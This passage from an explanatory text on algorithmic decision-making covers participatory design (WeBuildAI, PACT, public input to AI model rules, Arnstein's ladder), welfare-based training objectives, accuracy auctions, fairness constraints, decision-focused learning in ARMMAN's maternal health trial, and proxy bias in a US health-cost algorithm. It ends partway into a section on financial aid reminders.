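Here x is the list of the recipient's factors, and βᵢ is the list of weights that person i gives them. The formula multiplies each factor by its weight and adds the results. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the model also adds random variation that follows a bell curve. Suppose a volunteer's weights are −1 for travel time and +2 for poverty, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A nearby pantry with a travel time of 0.2 and poverty of 0.3 scores −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4. A distant shelter with a travel time of 0.6 and poverty of 0.7 scores −0.6 + 1.4 = 0.8. If the random variation in the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1, then under the model, the volunteer has about a 66% chance of choosing the shelter.

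Participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then compared them with the fitted model without knowing which was which. Ten of the 15 people who got this far preferred the fitted model. One man from a recipient organisation kept his own rules, although they matched 76% of his answers to new questions and the fitted model matched 90%. He thought that policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. His choice is a good reason not to judge whether a model represents people by how accurately it predicts their choices. People's answers also depended on how they were asked. One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote rules but gave more weight to travel time when she compared cases, which reminded her of daily operations.

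When a donation arrives, each model votes by ranking every eligible recipient, and a recipient earns more points the higher it ranks. This method is called the Borda count. Participants had discussed how much influence each group should have, and on average they gave 46% to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

Suppose there are three recipients. A first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place none. Staff and volunteers, with 65 of the 100 votes, rank a pantry first, a shelter second and a school third. The other groups, with 35 votes, rank the shelter first, the school second and the pantry third. The pantry gets 65 × 2 = 130 points. The shelter gets 65 + 35 × 2 = 135, the highest score, although most votes put the pantry first. The dispatcher sees the 12 highest-scoring organisations, along with how each group ranked them, and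 makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Inequality fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 on the Gini index, which runs from 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 when one gets them all. The algorithm also sent donations to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and shortened the median journey from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results are simulated, so they cannot show whether anyone would have eaten better.

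The evidence on power is mixed. Participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm fairer, and many felt more sympathy for the charity. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after she learned that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food. Lee and colleagues argue that participants could not gain by misstating their preferences, because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. That unpredictability also meant participants could not use their models to secure a particular result. The people who eat the food had no models. Recipient organisations often lacked reliable contact details for them, and Lee and colleagues left their inclusion to later work.

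### Letting a community judge the project

WeBuildAI gave people a say in how an algorithm should distribute food, after others had decided to build it. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, want affected communities to decide whether a project should exist and whether it has succeeded. Under their framework, PACT, a project succeeds if it expands people's capabilities, especially those of the most vulnerable.

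Researchers who follow PACT first identify everyone the project may affect and try to bring at least one member of each group onto a panel. They compensate the panel members and agree at the start that the community's representatives can end the project. The panel then discusses what people want to be able to do. Bondi and colleagues suggest looking for abilities that lead to others, such as reading, which can help a person find work and take part in politics. The team designs a system only after this discussion. The community keeps judging the system by its effects on the chosen capabilities, both during development and after launch, so a highly accurate model would fail if it left people less able to live as they wished.

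Bondi and colleagues prefer discussion to a simple vote, because a majority might favour a polluting factory beside a river even though the people who live there would lose their quality of life. They hope that, with a good moderator, people who disagree about values can still find decisions that everyone could reasonably accept. They point to vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation process that uses software to find common ground on proposed laws.

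PACT is a proposal, and Bondi and colleagues do not endorse any particular way of measuring capabilities. Involving the right people is also difficult. Bondi and colleagues describe two workshops in Mumbai on AI and tuberculosis where participants quickly identified needs that AI researchers alone would have missed. They list domain experts, non-profits, health officials, industry experts and researchers as participants, but not patients.

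### Public input to an AI system's rules

A food charity can meet most of the people it works with, but the company behind a chat assistant cannot. Some companies write down how their assistants should behave, and according to an article in Lawfare, these documents influence training and therefore how the assistants act. In principle, then, people who have a say in the document also have a say in how the system behaves.

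*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early experiment in which researchers trained one model on principles gathered from a representative sample of US adults and another on the AI company Anthropic's own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test and was equally accurate on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review 5 to 20 prompts each on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Researchers turned the disagreements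 into proposed changes to the Model Spec, some written by staff and others by an automated process, and sent them through the company's internal review.

OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) names tailored political content and erotica for adults as the two public preferences the company did not adopt. The reviewers had reasons that participants had not considered, including the risk of large-scale political manipulation. But the participants never read the Model Spec, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant, so the 80% figure does not mean that 80% of people approve of the rules.

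Rankings also leave out why people prefer an answer. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) presents a method for writing an assistant's principles partly from the reasons people give for their choices and partly from their general values. This could keep a company from misinterpreting a ranking, but the company would still decide whether to use the principles.

### Arnstein's ladder

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation at the US housing department, proposed grading such efforts on eight levels, according to how much power citizens have over the outcome. She illustrated the levels with federal anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes. The examples below apply the levels to Maria's bank.

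| Level | What the bank would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Put borrowers on a committee meant to win their support for the model |
| 2. Therapy | Send refused applicants to money-management classes and leave the refusals alone |
| 3. Informing | Publish the factors that the model uses |
| 4. Consultation | Survey borrowers about those factors |
| 5. Placation | Give borrowers two of the 12 seats on the board that approves the model |
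| 6. Partnership | Negotiate the lending rules with a borrowers' association |
| 7. Delegated power | Give borrowers most of the seats, or a veto |
| 8. Citizen control | Let borrowers run the lender |

Arnstein regarded levels 1 and 2 as no participation, and levels 3 to 5 as tokenism, because officials could still ignore what citizens said. To illustrate therapy, she describes a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. When he complained to a local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to childcare classes instead of investigating the hospital.

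OpenAI's survey was consultation, because people gave opinions and the company decided what to do with them. WeBuildAI came close to partnership for the people who had models, although staff had the most votes and a dispatcher made the final choice. The people who ate the food were not involved. A PACT panel that can end a project has a veto, which puts it near the top of the ladder.

A higher place on Arnstein's ladder is not always better. Borrowers who ran a bank might vote themselves cheap loans and turn newcomers away. Participation also takes time. Arnstein mentions elected residents in Providence, Rhode Island, who attended three to five meetings a week, and few people would want to do that for every algorithm that affects them. Lee and colleagues accept that an organisation can design an algorithm alone when everyone agrees on the measure, such as the shortest journey for volunteers.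 Arnstein acknowledges that real cases might need 150 levels, and that neither citizens nor officials all share one view.

### Does consultation just make power look legitimate?

Arnstein's main complaint was that participation without power lets officials claim they considered every side while only some sides benefit. At a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, officials asked some residents to vote by a show of hands on each part of a plan they had not helped to write, including a health clinic. Almost nobody votes against a health clinic, but officials could then say that the residents had taken part in planning. An AI company could use a survey to make the same kind of claim.

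WeBuildAI gives this worry some support. Participants became more sympathetic to the charity partly because they saw how difficult its decisions were. That sympathy may have been deserved, but a company could produce the same feeling with a consultation that had no effect on its decisions, so reports of trust are weak evidence that people have gained power.

Consultation sometimes changes the result. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the programme set up credit institutions instead of classes. This helped the residents, but it depended on planners who were willing to listen, because consultation alone gave the residents no way to stop the classes.

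OpenAI's experience suggests another reason to keep some decisions out of a survey. Participants judged each answer separately, without weighing one principle against another, and a company responsible for millions of users should not let 1,000 people waive a safety rule on that basis. But the company need not make all these decisions itself, because an outside body with more time and expert advice could also weigh the risks. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments.

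People's influence over a system also depends on when they are consulted. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026), in *Designing for Proactive Accountability*, draw on Detroit's food sovereignty movement, in which residents seek control over their own food supply. They object that communities usually have little power over new technology until it has harmed them. A bank can still drop the idea of using a model if it consults borrowers before buying it, but after the launch it will probably discuss only adjustments.

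*Democracy's Compression Problem*, from Reboot Democracy, sets conditions for governments that use AI to summarise public comments. The summaries should preserve disagreement, let people trace each conclusion to what someone said and challenge it, and be clearly connected to decisions that matter. To test the last condition before any consultation, the organiser can state which decisions are open and what answers would change them, and should call the exercise market research if no answer would.

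### When people choose what an outside measure ranks lower

People who are given power may use it in ways an expert thinks will leave them worse off. Sometimes the expert is missing something. A measure based on prices would have ranked Denver's local shops as a bad choice, but it would have left out the credit.

In other cases the people choosing don't know their options. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. Most did not know what else they could have, and assumed that a modest request was more likely to succeed. If they had known that free health insurance was possible, they might have ranked playgrounds lower. The surveys' designers should have listed the insurance and asked again, because providing it without asking would still have meant guessing what the mothers wanted.

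Deciding what to do is harder when people understand their options. Suppose Maria knows that many new cleaning businesses fail and that she would probably earn more by keeping her job, but she wants to work for herself. A measure of expected income ranks buying the van below keeping her job. Her choice of work is the kind of strategic choice Kabeer has in mind, and the forecast gives an average for people like Maria without accounting for how much she values independence. If she bears most of the risk, the case for respecting her choice is strong. The bank can still decline to risk its own money, but if it is the only lender in town, refusing the loan has much the same effect as forbidding her to start the business.

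A group's choice needs more limits, because what some members want may harm others. Bondi and colleagues say that communities should define social good, but they also insist on protecting basic entitlements and giving priority to the most vulnerable. A community that voted to exclude its poorest members would not meet their standard. These limits are reasonable, but they come from the designers, so PACT does not leave the definition of good entirely to the community.

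Bondi and colleagues also consider a case where a community accepts elephant hunting but the designers want to prevent poaching. They advise the designers to look for such differences early, try to resolve them through discussion and, if that fails, consider ending the project. Leaving would let the designers avoid both imposing their values on the community and acting against those values, though the elephants, as bystanders, would have no say either way.

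## Writing social welfare into the training objective

A community panel can tell developers what people want from a system, but training needs a single number as its objective. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, propose taking that number from welfare economics, which studies how to share limited resources for the greatest social benefit. Their formula is a social welfare function, a rule that scores an outcome for a whole population:

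welfare(π; w) = E[w(x) × u(x, y; π)]

Here x is what the system knows about a person, and y is the true answer for that person. The policy π determines who gets what, usually based on a model's predictions. The utility u is how much the person benefits under the policy, the weight w is how much that benefit counts, and E means the average over the population. Someone has to choose w, and economists call them the social planner.

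### Accuracy as a special case

Three assumptions turn this formula into accuracy. In the table, h(x) is the model's prediction for a person.

| Assumption | Welfare is then the average of |
|---|---|
| None | w(x) × u(x, y; π) |
| Everyone counts equally, so w(x) = 1 | u(x, y; π) |
| The decision is simply the prediction, so π = h | u(x, y; h) |
| A correct prediction is worth 1 to everyone and a wrong one 0 | 1 if h(x) = y, otherwise 0 |

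Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, so a developer who trains a model for accuracy is already maximizing a welfare function, one that treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. That is a value judgement, even if the developer never thought about it. It is reasonable for an app that sorts holiday photographs, where a mistake matters about equally to everyone, but harder to defend for a medical test.

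Suppose a city website tells 100 households whether they qualify for a grant. For 90 of them, the grant is a small rebate, and a correct answer is worth 1 unit. For the other 10, who are behind on their rent, it is worth 12 units.

| | Correct among the 90 | Correct among the ten | Accuracy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 2 | 87% | 85 × 1 + 2 × 12 = 109 |
| Model B | 75 | 9 | 84% | 75 × 1 + 9 × 12 = 183 |

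Model A is more accurate, but model B does much more good. Replacing A with B loses ten correct answers among the 90 households that are current on their rent and gains seven among the ten that are behind. B is therefore better if a correct answer is worth more than 10/7 (about 1.4) times as much to a household that is behind as to one that is current.

The weights can reverse this result. Suppose the ten households are instead wealthy ones waiting for large tax refunds, and the city decides to count a benefit to them one-tenth as much as a benefit to the others. Model A then scores 85 + 2.4 = 87.4 and model B scores 75 + 10.8 = 85.8, so A is better.

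Once the developer knows what a correct answer is worth to each person, adding those values to training is simple. The training procedure multiplies the model's penalty on each person's case by that person's value. If the model gave the true answer a probability of 0.1, the usual penalty of −ln(0.1), or 2.3, becomes 27.6 for a household with 12 units at stake, so that mistake has more influence on training. Researchers have long used unequal penalties, an approach called cost-sensitive learning. Rosenfeld and Xu object that this work neglects how people respond, for example by exaggerating what they have at stake.

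A system can sometimes raise welfare without losing accuracy. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, describe a population in which, for a third of people, the available facts don't help predict the answer, which is equally likely to be yes or no. Any prediction for this third will be right half the time, so the choice doesn't affect accuracy. But if a correct "yes" is worth 3 and a correct "no" is worth 1, predicting "yes" for all of them averages 1.5 per person, compared with 0.5 for "no".

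### Other ways to add up benefits

A planner who cares about inequality can use a different formula. Suppose one policy gives three people utilities of 1, 1 and 10, and another gives each of them 3. Rosenfeld and Xu list several rules that would score these policies differently.

| Rule | Policy giving 1, 1, 10 | Policy giving 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | 3 |
| Average minus 0.1 × variance | 2.2 | 3 |
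| Geometric mean (the cube root of the product) | 2.15 | 3 |
| Utility of the worst-off person | 1 | 3 |

Only the plain average favours the unequal policy. The geometric mean and the lowest utility suit incomes better than predictions that are either right or wrong. Both models for the grants website give some households a wrong answer, worth 0, so both models score 0 under either rule, and neither rule can help the city choose.

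### Where weights and utilities come from

The planner can choose the weights directly, for example to favour people on low incomes. This makes the choice easy to inspect, but the planner still has to find out how much each person would benefit.

Another approach is to work backwards from past decisions. Rosenfeld and Xu cite work by Björkegren and colleagues as an example of inferring social preferences from a policy. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, explain the underlying logic. If a planner has divided a limited budget in the best possible way, then for each person i,

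wᵢ × mᵢ = k

where mᵢ is what person i would gain from a little more of the resource, and k is the same for everyone. If the products differed, the planner could increase welfare by moving some of the resource from one person to another. Suppose a city gives out grants in such a way that another $100 would be worth 4 units to a poor household and 1 unit to a comfortable one. If the city considers this division ideal, it must be counting the comfortable household's welfare four times as heavily.

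Few city councils would defend that weighting in public, so the calculation is useful for exposing a policy's priorities. It is less reliable as a source of weights for a new system, because it assumes that the city was trying to maximize welfare and knew what each household would gain. The division might instead reflect an old rule that nobody had reviewed. The calculation is also less precise for yes-or-no decisions, because many sets of weights would lead to the same choices.

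The remaining option is to ask people what a correct prediction is worth to them.

### Accuracy auctions

Suppose the grants website asks each household how much it has at stake and uses the replies as weights in training. Sadi and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of models and penalties, increasing a person's weight can never make a correct prediction for that person wrong, and may make a wrong one correct. Every household therefore has a reason to claim the highest value allowed. If they all do, the weights are equal and the system is maximizing accuracy again.

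Their solution has two stages. The first is an auction in which the people whose records will be used for training submit bids, and the system trains a model with the bids as weights. A person pays nothing if the model's prediction for them is wrong. If it is right, they pay the lowest bid that would still have produced a correct prediction, given everyone else's bids. To find that amount, the system retrains the model with different bids for that person.

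This payment rule removes the reason to lie. Suppose a correct prediction is worth 12 to Ana, and the model will be right about her if she bids at least 5. If she bids 12, she gets a correct prediction, pays 5 and comes out 7 ahead. Bidding 20 would change nothing, since she would still pay 5, and bidding 4 would lose her the correct prediction. If a correct prediction were worth only 3 to her, bidding enough to get it would mean paying 5, which is more than it was worth.

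In the second stage, the system trains the final model with the bids as values. People who use the model later neither bid nor pay.

Most bidders would also pay nothing, because the model would be right about them even if they bid zero. Those who pay are close to the boundary between the model's two answers, where one person's weight can change the prediction. Sadi and colleagues prove that, for common linear models, the expected total of all payments stays below a fixed limit however many people take part. A larger sample puts more people near the boundary but gives each of them less influence over where it lies, and the two effects cancel out. The result does not extend to nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar past cases, so one person can keep a large influence over nearby predictions. When similar people have different recorded answers, total payments under these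 models grow in proportion to the number of participants.

Sadi and colleagues used US census records from New Jersey to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They assigned a value to how much each person stood to gain from a correct prediction, rather than collecting bids from real people. In one test, people who worked more than 40 hours a week had the most to gain. Training on these values raised welfare by up to 5%, with little loss of accuracy. In another, the value depended on whether the person earned more than $50,000. Welfare rose by up to 23%, but accuracy fell by up to 21%. The gain from a welfare objective therefore depends heavily on how unequal the stakes are, which these experiments assumed rather than measured.

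At most 20 people paid in the main tests, and their share fell from 1.5% towards zero as the sample grew. These results depend on how developers tune the model. In an additional test, about 2,058 of 10,000 people paid when one of the same training methods used very little regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple.

An auction would be difficult to use in practice. To work out who received a correct prediction, the system needs to know the right answer for every bidder, so bidders might reasonably ask for that answer instead of paying for a prediction. Sadi and colleagues also acknowledge that people often bid untruthfully even when honesty is in their interest, and that some may be unable to afford a bid that matches their true stake. A household behind on its rent might bid less than a rich one with little at stake. The city could pay on people's behalf, as Sadi and colleagues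 suggest, but households that never bore the cost would again have a reason to exaggerate their stake.

### Fairness constraints

Much of the earlier research on social goals in machine learning used fairness constraints. These usually keep accuracy as the objective but limit how differently a model can treat two groups:

maximize accuracy, subject to |r₁ − r₀| ≤ ε

Here r₁ and r₀ are the same rate measured in each group, such as the share of applicants the model approves or the share of its predictions that are wrong. The tolerance ε is the largest gap allowed between them, so a smaller ε makes the constraint stricter.

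A constraint on the gap between groups does not control the level of benefit. A lender that approves 10% of each group satisfies it as well as one that approves 40% of each. A welfare objective would distinguish between these lenders, but it can allow a large gap between groups when the average is high. If serving a minority group well is difficult, a system that maximizes average welfare may serve it badly unless the planner gives its members extra weight.

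Hu and Chen show that tightening a fairness constraint can leave both groups worse off. Suppose a lender approves 50% of men and 40% of women, a gap of ten percentage points. A stricter constraint might produce a model that approves 42% of men and 38% of women. The gap is now four points, so the model counts as fairer, but fewer men and fewer women get loans. The lender loses too, because the new model fits the data less well.

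Hu and Chen's proof concerns support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. They measured each group's welfare by the share of its members who received the favourable prediction, and tracked how individuals' predictions changed with ε. Within some ranges of ε, a stricter constraint changed nobody's prediction but still made the model fit the data less well. At other points, it turned favourable predictions into unfavourable ones. They found both patterns in Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, where the welfare of men and women sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the constraint became stricter.

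This result is a good reason not to assume that a smaller gap helps the disadvantaged group. It doesn't show that fairness constraints usually cause harm, and it depends on treating every favourable prediction as a benefit, though a borrower who would have defaulted may be better off without the loan. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) adds that constraints can do harm when the benefits they assume differ from people's real ones, but that they help the disadvantaged group whenever the assumed and real benefits identify the same group as disadvantaged. A lender could compare approvals before and after tightening a constraint, and reject any change that lowers them for both groups.

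### Training on the decision

The grants website gives people a prediction, but many systems use predictions to decide how to share something scarce. An error then matters only if it changes the decision. Suppose a health worker has time for one phone call, which would be worth 5 units to Asha and 4 to Bina. One model predicts 4.4 for Asha and 4.6 for Bina. Both predictions are off by 0.6, and the worker calls Bina. Another model predicts 9 for Asha and 1 for Bina. Those predictions are off by 4 and 3, but the worker calls Asha, who benefits more.

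In decision-focused learning, developers train a model on the quality of the decisions made from its predictions. *Efficient Public Health Intervention Planning Using Decomposition-Based Decision-Focused Learning* (2024) contrasts this with ordinary training, which minimizes a standard measure of prediction error. The best-documented use of the method outside simulations is a programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian maternal and child health non-profit.

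ARMMAN sends free automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the World Bank's poverty line. Around 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them to keep listening and to deal with problems, but can reach only a small share each week.

To help ARMMAN choose which women to call, researchers treated a woman as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Their model uses facts such as her age, income and education to predict the probability that she will be engaged next week, with and without a call, both if she is engaged now and if she is not. A calculation turns these four probabilities into a priority score called the Whittle index. A woman's index is the smallest hypothetical bonus for not calling her that would make not calling as attractive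 to the planner as calling, so it is high when a call would greatly improve her future engagement. Health workers phone the women with the highest scores.

The researchers trained this model in two ways. In the two-stage method, they first fitted the probabilities to past records as closely as possible, and only then calculated the scores. In the decision-focused method, training covers the whole sequence. It goes from probabilities to scores to a plan for whom to call, and uses past records to estimate how much engagement that plan would have produced. It then adjusts the model to increase the estimate, using the chain rule from calculus:

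dV/dθ = dV/dπ × dπ/dS × dS/dP × dP/dθ

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, P for the probabilities, S for the scores, π for the plan and V for the estimated engagement. Each factor measures how much a small change at one step affects the next. With a strict cut-off between women who get a call and women who do not, a slight change in a score usually leaves the list as it was. The factor linking S to π would then usually be zero, which gives no guidance for adjusting θ. The researchers therefore used a smooth version of the plan during training.

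### The ARMMAN trial

*Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Maternal and Child Health* (Verma, Mate and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods in a randomised trial with 9,000 women who had joined the programme between April and June 2022. One group of 3,000 received no calls from health workers. In the other two groups, a different model for each group chose 300 women a week for calls over six weeks. The researchers followed everyone for four more weeks. All the women kept receiving the automated messages.

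The main outcome was engagement drops, the fall in the number of engaged women since the start of the trial, added up week by week. The group without calls had 1,765 drops.

| | Two-stage | Decision-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement drops prevented, compared with no calls | 181 (10%) | 560 (31%) |
| p-value for that comparison | 0.48 | 0.024 |
| Average error in the predicted probabilities, all women | 0.25 | 0.31 |
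| Average error for the women a call would have helped most | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Share of the chosen women who belonged on the ideal list | 22% | 41% |

The decision-focused model predicted less accurately overall but made better choices about which women to call. It was slightly more accurate about the women who mattered most for the decision, and its list overlapped more with the ideal list, which the researchers worked out afterwards from how the women had behaved. Each model scheduled 1,800 calls, which produced about one extra week of engagement for every three calls under the decision-focused model and one for every ten under the two-stage model.

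There is fairly good evidence that calls chosen by the decision-focused model helped, but weaker evidence that it beat the two-stage model. Verma, Mate and colleagues compared each model with no calls, and did not report a test comparing the two models directly on the main outcome. A rough calculation from their figures gives a p-value of about 0.12 for that comparison, so chance could explain the difference. They did find a significant difference in how women's listening changed in the two weeks after a call. Women chosen by the decision-focused model listened to 17 more seconds of a typical one-minute message than before, while women chosen by the two-stage model listened to 7 more seconds. But the models chose different women, and some might have started listening again without a call.

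The two-stage method had done better in an earlier seven-week trial of 23,003 women, where it reduced engagement drops by 32% compared with no calls (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026, *Decisions and Deployment*). Calling women in a fixed rotation reduced them by only 5%, which was not statistically significant. Because the two-stage method achieved 32% in one trial and 10% in the next, the exact size of its gap with the decision-focused method is uncertain.

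More data would probably narrow the gap. A model that predicted every probability perfectly would also produce the best decisions, so the two methods differ only because models make mistakes. In simulations by Verma, Mate and colleagues, the advantage of decision-focused learning was largest when data were scarce and shrank as data grew. ARMMAN had little data on what happens after a call, since only 3% of the recorded weekly changes followed one. Decision-focused learning also ties a model to one decision. In simulations, its performance fell by up to 6% when the number of calls available differed from the number used in training.

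The trial measured engagement, which is only a proxy for health. A woman can listen to a message about iron tablets and still be unable to buy them. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial with 34,453 women, in which some received calls chosen by a decision-focused model and others received no calls. Interviewers who did not know which women had received calls asked about health knowledge and behaviour after the birth. In the first two of three cohorts, 30.6% of women in the call group were still taking calcium tablets, compared with 24.4% of similar women in the control group (p = 0.041). The figures for iron tablets were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098), which is not a significant difference at the usual 5% level.

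These results are encouraging but uncertain. Of the 22 questions that Dasgupta and colleagues tabulated, only those on calcium and the baby's birth weight showed differences significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. The third cohort showed no significant differences. Dasgupta and colleagues attribute this to its higher level of listening even without calls, which is plausible but untested. The trial did not include the two-stage method, so it cannot show whether training on decisions improves health more than training on predictions does.

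ARMMAN's system had served more than 350,000 mothers by 2024. Its objective awards one point for each week that any woman is engaged, so, like accuracy, it assumes that the stakes are the same for everyone. A week of advice may be worth far more to a woman expecting her first child than to one who has heard it before. In the trial, the women who listened least gained the most from the decision-focused calls, which a planner concerned about inequality would welcome. Effects on other groups are harder to check. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) notes that the data contain nothing on religion or caste. ARMMAN's staff looked at the women the model selected and saw no specific bias, but without those records nobody could calculate whether the calls favoured one group.

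### Objections to a welfare objective

Some researchers would keep values out of training by building the most accurate model they can and leaving officials to decide separately how to use it. Rosenfeld and Xu accept that this is reasonable but doubt that it will be enough. Separating prediction from decisions has advantages when data are plentiful, because several agencies can use one set of good predictions for different purposes, and a new government can change its priorities without retraining the model. Training the model for the decision itself makes more sense when data are scarce and the decision is fixed, as it was for ARMMAN.

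A more basic objection is that nobody can compare one person's benefit with another's. If one household says a correct answer is worth 12 and another says 1, they may be using different scales. Differences in scale do not show up in the formula, because it uses only the product of weight and utility. An official who thinks the ten households matter one-tenth as much and an economist who thinks they exaggerated tenfold will get the same totals and choose model A.

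A rough comparison is often enough. Model B is better as long as a correct answer is worth at least one and a half times as much to households behind on their rent as to other households, and most people would accept that it is, even if they disagree on the exact number. Comparisons are less useful when different values that reasonable people would defend favor different models. A developer can check for this by recalculating with different values before choosing a model.

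Welfare objectives also give a lot of power to the planner, which Rosenfeld and Xu describe as a real or fictitious body that represents society's preferences. Societies disagree about those preferences, so someone has to choose the weights. An elected government has some claim to do so, though the case of Salta's elected governor suggests that election doesn't guarantee good choices. A company that sets the weights for its own customers has a weaker claim, especially if its profits depend on the result. Training for accuracy instead doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives everyone equal stakes by default. A procedure like WeBuildAI's could let the people affected help set the weights.

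Verma, Mate and colleagues say they worked with ARMMAN's field staff, researchers in social work and public health, and ethics experts, but they do not say that mothers helped choose the objective. Any woman in the programme could request a call by ringing a free number and hanging up. This gave her some control over the help she received but no say in the system's objective.

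## Choosing what to predict: proxies, risk and benefit

A welfare objective needs something measurable, and developers often choose a quantity that is already in their records. Many US health systems run care programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses a dedicated nurse and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisers use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Health systems treated this prediction as a measure of how ill the patient would be.

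### An algorithm that predicted spending

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The product predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so an audit comparing predicted with actual spending would have found little sign of bias. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, about 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

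The gap arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. All of them had insurance, but poverty can still make it hard to find transport or time off work, and discrimination or distrust of doctors can also reduce the care people get. The product did not use race as an input. It correctly learned from insurance claims that some very ill people cost relatively little, so it gave them lower scores.

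Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used the patients' actual health during the year, which a real system would have to predict. To see what a real system could achieve, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target.

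| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The last model is the worst of the three when judged on spending but the best when judged on illness. It also nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the group that gets help.

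The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to include this change in a later version.

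It is unclear whether that happened. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies the product as ImpactPro, from the company Optum, and lists it among systems still in use. The paper gives the product's target as healthcare costs but takes this from the 2019 study, so it does not show whether Optum had changed the target by 2023.

A better target helps only if the organisation wants what the target measures. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* suggests that the health systems may have wanted only to cut costs. In that case spending was a good target for their purpose, and critics should object to the purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme was partly meant to save money, but they cite evidence that such programmes mainly prevent medical emergencies and do not reduce costs overall. Predicting total spending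 was therefore a doubtful choice even for an organisation that cared only about money.

### Risk and benefit

Even with a perfect forecast of illness, a health system that selects the sickest patients is assuming that they gain most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems make this assumption because each patient's benefit is hard to estimate.

A person's baseline risk, r₀, is their chance of a bad outcome without help. If their chance with help is r₁, the treatment effect is the reduction in risk, r₀ − r₁. An organisation that targets risk helps the people with the highest r₀, and one that targets benefit helps those with the largest r₀ − r₁.

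Suppose a school has two tutoring places and four students who might fail a course.

| Student | Chance of failing without tutoring | Chance with tutoring | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Beth | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Carla | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Dev | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

If the school chooses by risk, it tutors Amir and Beth and prevents 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 failures on average. If it chooses by benefit, it tutors Carla and Dev and prevents 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, four times as many. Even choosing two students at random would prevent 0.375 on average. A more accurate risk model would not help, because the risks in the table are already exact.

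The two rankings can also agree. If tutoring halved every student's chance of failing, Amir would gain most and Dev least, so the school could safely choose students by risk. Whether the rankings agree depends on how the effect of the help varies with risk, which differs between kinds of help. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (2026), which compares statistical methods for estimating this variation, includes scenarios in which a treatment works better for people at high risk and others in which it works worse for them.

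### Financial aid reminders

A large experiment in New York tested both ways of choosing. US college students must reapply for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the date their colleges set. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the design organisation ideas42 sent extra texts and emails to randomly chosen community college students, while the others got only the usual emails. The reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43% in the first year and from 38% to 50% in the second.

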